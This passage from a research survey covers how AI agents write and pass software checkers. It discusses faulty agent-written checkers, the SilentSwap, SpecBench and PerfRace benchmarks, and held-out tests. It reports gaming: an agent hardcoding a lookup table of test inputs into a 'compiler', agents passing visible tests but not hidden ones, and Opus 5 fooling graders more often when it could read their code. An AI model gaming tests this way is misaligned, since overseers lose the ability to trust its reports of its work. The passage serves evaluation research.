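| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4 | 94.6 | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 54.0 |
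| Kimi K3 | 70.2 | 83.2 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8 | 96.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7 | 82.5 | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1 | 89.5 | 10.6 |

All 19 models were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The high rejection rates are partly due to the many checkers that rejected every solution to their task, and so could not tell the requested change from a substitute. In the records of nine models, these checkers produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections.

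GPT-6 Astra wrote one of the faulty checkers. It was for a bug in Django, a web framework. The bug made some database queries refer to the wrong model, Django's term for the description of a table. Astra's checker rejected any patch that changed a file named "__init__.py". Nothing in the task forbade this, and the reference repair changes "fields/__init__.py". The checker rejected all four valid patches without running any.

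The agent had tested its checker before submitting it. It wrote one good patch and one bad one, then fixed problems with patch formatting and resetting the environment until the checker accepted the good patch and rejected the bad one. But the good patch changed a different file, "query.py", so it didn't test the unjustified rule. More patches to "query.py" wouldn't have exposed the rule either. Under three other combinations of harness and reasoning effort, Astra wrote checkers for this task that accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones.

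Some agents test their checker only on solutions that it already allows, which Yin and colleagues call confirmatory self-testing. They found this in 8 of the 16 faulty checkers they examined closely. In the other eight, the agent had never got a correct solution to pass. The researchers chose the 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common either problem is.

An agent that ran the Django checker on its own patch would not notice the checker's mistake, because the patch would pass. The mistake matters when the checker grades other agents or selects training examples, because it then rejects good work.

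Accepting substitutes was the less common error. In one task, the agent had to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email address unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8's checker tested the new location but didn't properly check the other two fields. It accepted all six valid solutions, but also 12 of the 18 invalid ones. Kimi K3's checker tested all three fields and accepted only two invalid solutions.

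Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a checker to something in the task. The agent should then confirm that the verdict stays the same when it varies a feature the task leaves open, and changes when it breaks one real requirement. They haven't tested whether this helps agents write better checkers.

### Five substitutions that every existing test misses

Some researchers plant substitutes to find out who notices them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SilentSwap from 100 software projects, each with a detailed requirements document and a set of tests. They changed five documented behaviours in the code and left each document unchanged.

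One of their examples is a program that scores answers. The document calls for an exact match, but the altered code accepts answers with a similar meaning. An existing test that compares "Paris" with "Paris" passes under both rules. A test that compares "NYC" with "New York City" can distinguish the rules, because only the altered code should count those answers as a match.

To build each substitution, one language model selected a documented behaviour, a second made the smallest change that would alter it and wrote a test for the difference, and a third checked that unrelated behaviour stayed the same. The researchers then required these results:

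| Version of the program | Existing tests | Test for this substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Original | pass | pass |
| With the substitution | pass | fail |

When a program contains five substitutions, a test could fail because of the wrong one. Sun and colleagues therefore also required each test to pass when only the other four were present and to fail when all five were. They kept only substitutions that the existing tests missed, so the benchmark doesn't show how often ordinary test suites miss a substitution.

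Eight models then tried to find the five changes from the document and the altered code. The study measures their answers in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Localization Score measures how closely the reported lines overlap the changed ones. A report counts only if it names the right file and the right function or other program element. The result is the average F1 over the five changes.
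- Localization Correctness is 1 if the model correctly locates all five changes, 0.5 if it locates three or four, and 0 otherwise.
- Change Correctness is 1 if the model fully explains the old and new behaviour for all five changes, 0.5 for four, and 0 otherwise.

Two language models scored the second and third measures, and the table gives the average of their scores. In each cell, the first figure is for a model that searched and read the code directly, and the second is for a model that used the researchers' Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph.

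| Model | Localization Score | Localization Correctness | Change Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.330 → 0.333 | 0.268 → 0.288 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.413 → 0.540 | 0.583 → 0.603 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.428 → 0.570 | 0.598 → 0.598 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.188 → 0.258 | 0.223 → 0.268 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.165 → 0.315 | 0.125 → 0.155 |
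| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.185 → 0.230 | 0.135 → 0.160 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 0.690 → 0.730 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.510 → 0.605 | 0.678 → 0.710 |

A program builds the graph without calling a language model. It groups lines of code by the condition that triggers them, the operation they perform and the result. It also links functions that call each other or share data, and puts the parts mentioned in the document first.

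The graph helped the models more with finding the changes than with explaining them. The average Localization Score rose from 0.41 to 0.56, while Change Correctness rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. The evidence for Localization Correctness is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two judges disagreed on whether the graph helped or hurt GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

The task was easier than real review in one respect, because the models knew there were exactly five changes and a reviewer normally doesn't know whether there are any. But all eight models ran with reasoning off or set low, so they could probably do better. The semantic tests caught all 500 substitutions, but their author knew exactly which change to look for.

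### What held-out tests add

If the agent can see the tests, it can write a program that passes them but does little else. Held-out tests are hidden from the agent while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and held-out tests on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel.

The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test would join the tables and then group the result, which the specification also requires. The study subtracts one pass rate from the other:

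gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three ways of searching for a solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones.

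In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code built around a lookup table of the test inputs. The table only works for programs it contains, so testing one new valid program is enough to distinguish it from a real compiler.

The gap is best read as the amount by which the visible tests overstate how well the program works. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the tests instead of the user. That label is too broad, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but makes a mistake where two features interact will produce the same kind of gap as one that memorises answers. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

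More attempts didn't reliably close the gap. The agents were using the visible tests to improve their programs, so they could keep fixing individual features without getting them to work together.

### When held-out tests stop being held out

Hiding the test code isn't enough if the agent keeps getting results from the tests. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PerfRace, a benchmark in which agents spend hours making real software run faster. The agent can submit at any time, and a judge outside its workspace checks each submission on hidden cases. The score is the largest speedup among the submissions that passed.

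The agent needs some feedback, and keeping the cases hidden prevents it from copying them. But each verdict gives it a little information about them, and repeated attempts also give a faulty program more chances to slip through. Suppose each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing. If the agent submits 20 of them and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

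The judge would avoid this problem by running a second set of cases only once, after the final change. If the agent receives those results to make more repairs, the next evaluation needs new cases.

Opus 5 fooled the hardened Terminal-Bench graders about five times as often when it could read their code, so keeping a grader's code secret can matter a lot.

### The cost of a better test

A test that rules out substitutes takes time to write. For PerfRace, Tan and colleagues had an agent try to fool each judge with incomplete programs, stored answers and programs that skipped work, while a person reviewed the results and asked for repairs. Preparing a task took 9.1 hours on average, although that includes setting up the software and making the timing reliable.

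A stricter test may also reject good work. When Zeng and colleagues let the fixer change graders without any of the three safeguards, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 93.1% to 71.2%. Checking a grader against known solutions catches only some of these errors. In one task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 known solutions but left out a file that a fresh agent's valid solution needed. The fixer restored the file only because the harness required a new solution before accepting the repair.

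If the agent writes the test, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the test and the work, as happened with the mail server. Another model might notice the error, but so might a person who, before the work begins, simply gives the agent one example of the result they want.

Whoever writes the test must also know what the request is for. Some file systems can make a clone that shares storage with the original until one of them changes. This clone passes the alteration test, and it works well for someone who wants to experiment on a disk image safely. But neither the clone nor an ordinary copy on the same disk is any use as a backup if the disk fails. The test for a backup is to disconnect the original disk and try to read the clone, and someone who knew only that the request was for a "clone" would have no reason to write that test.
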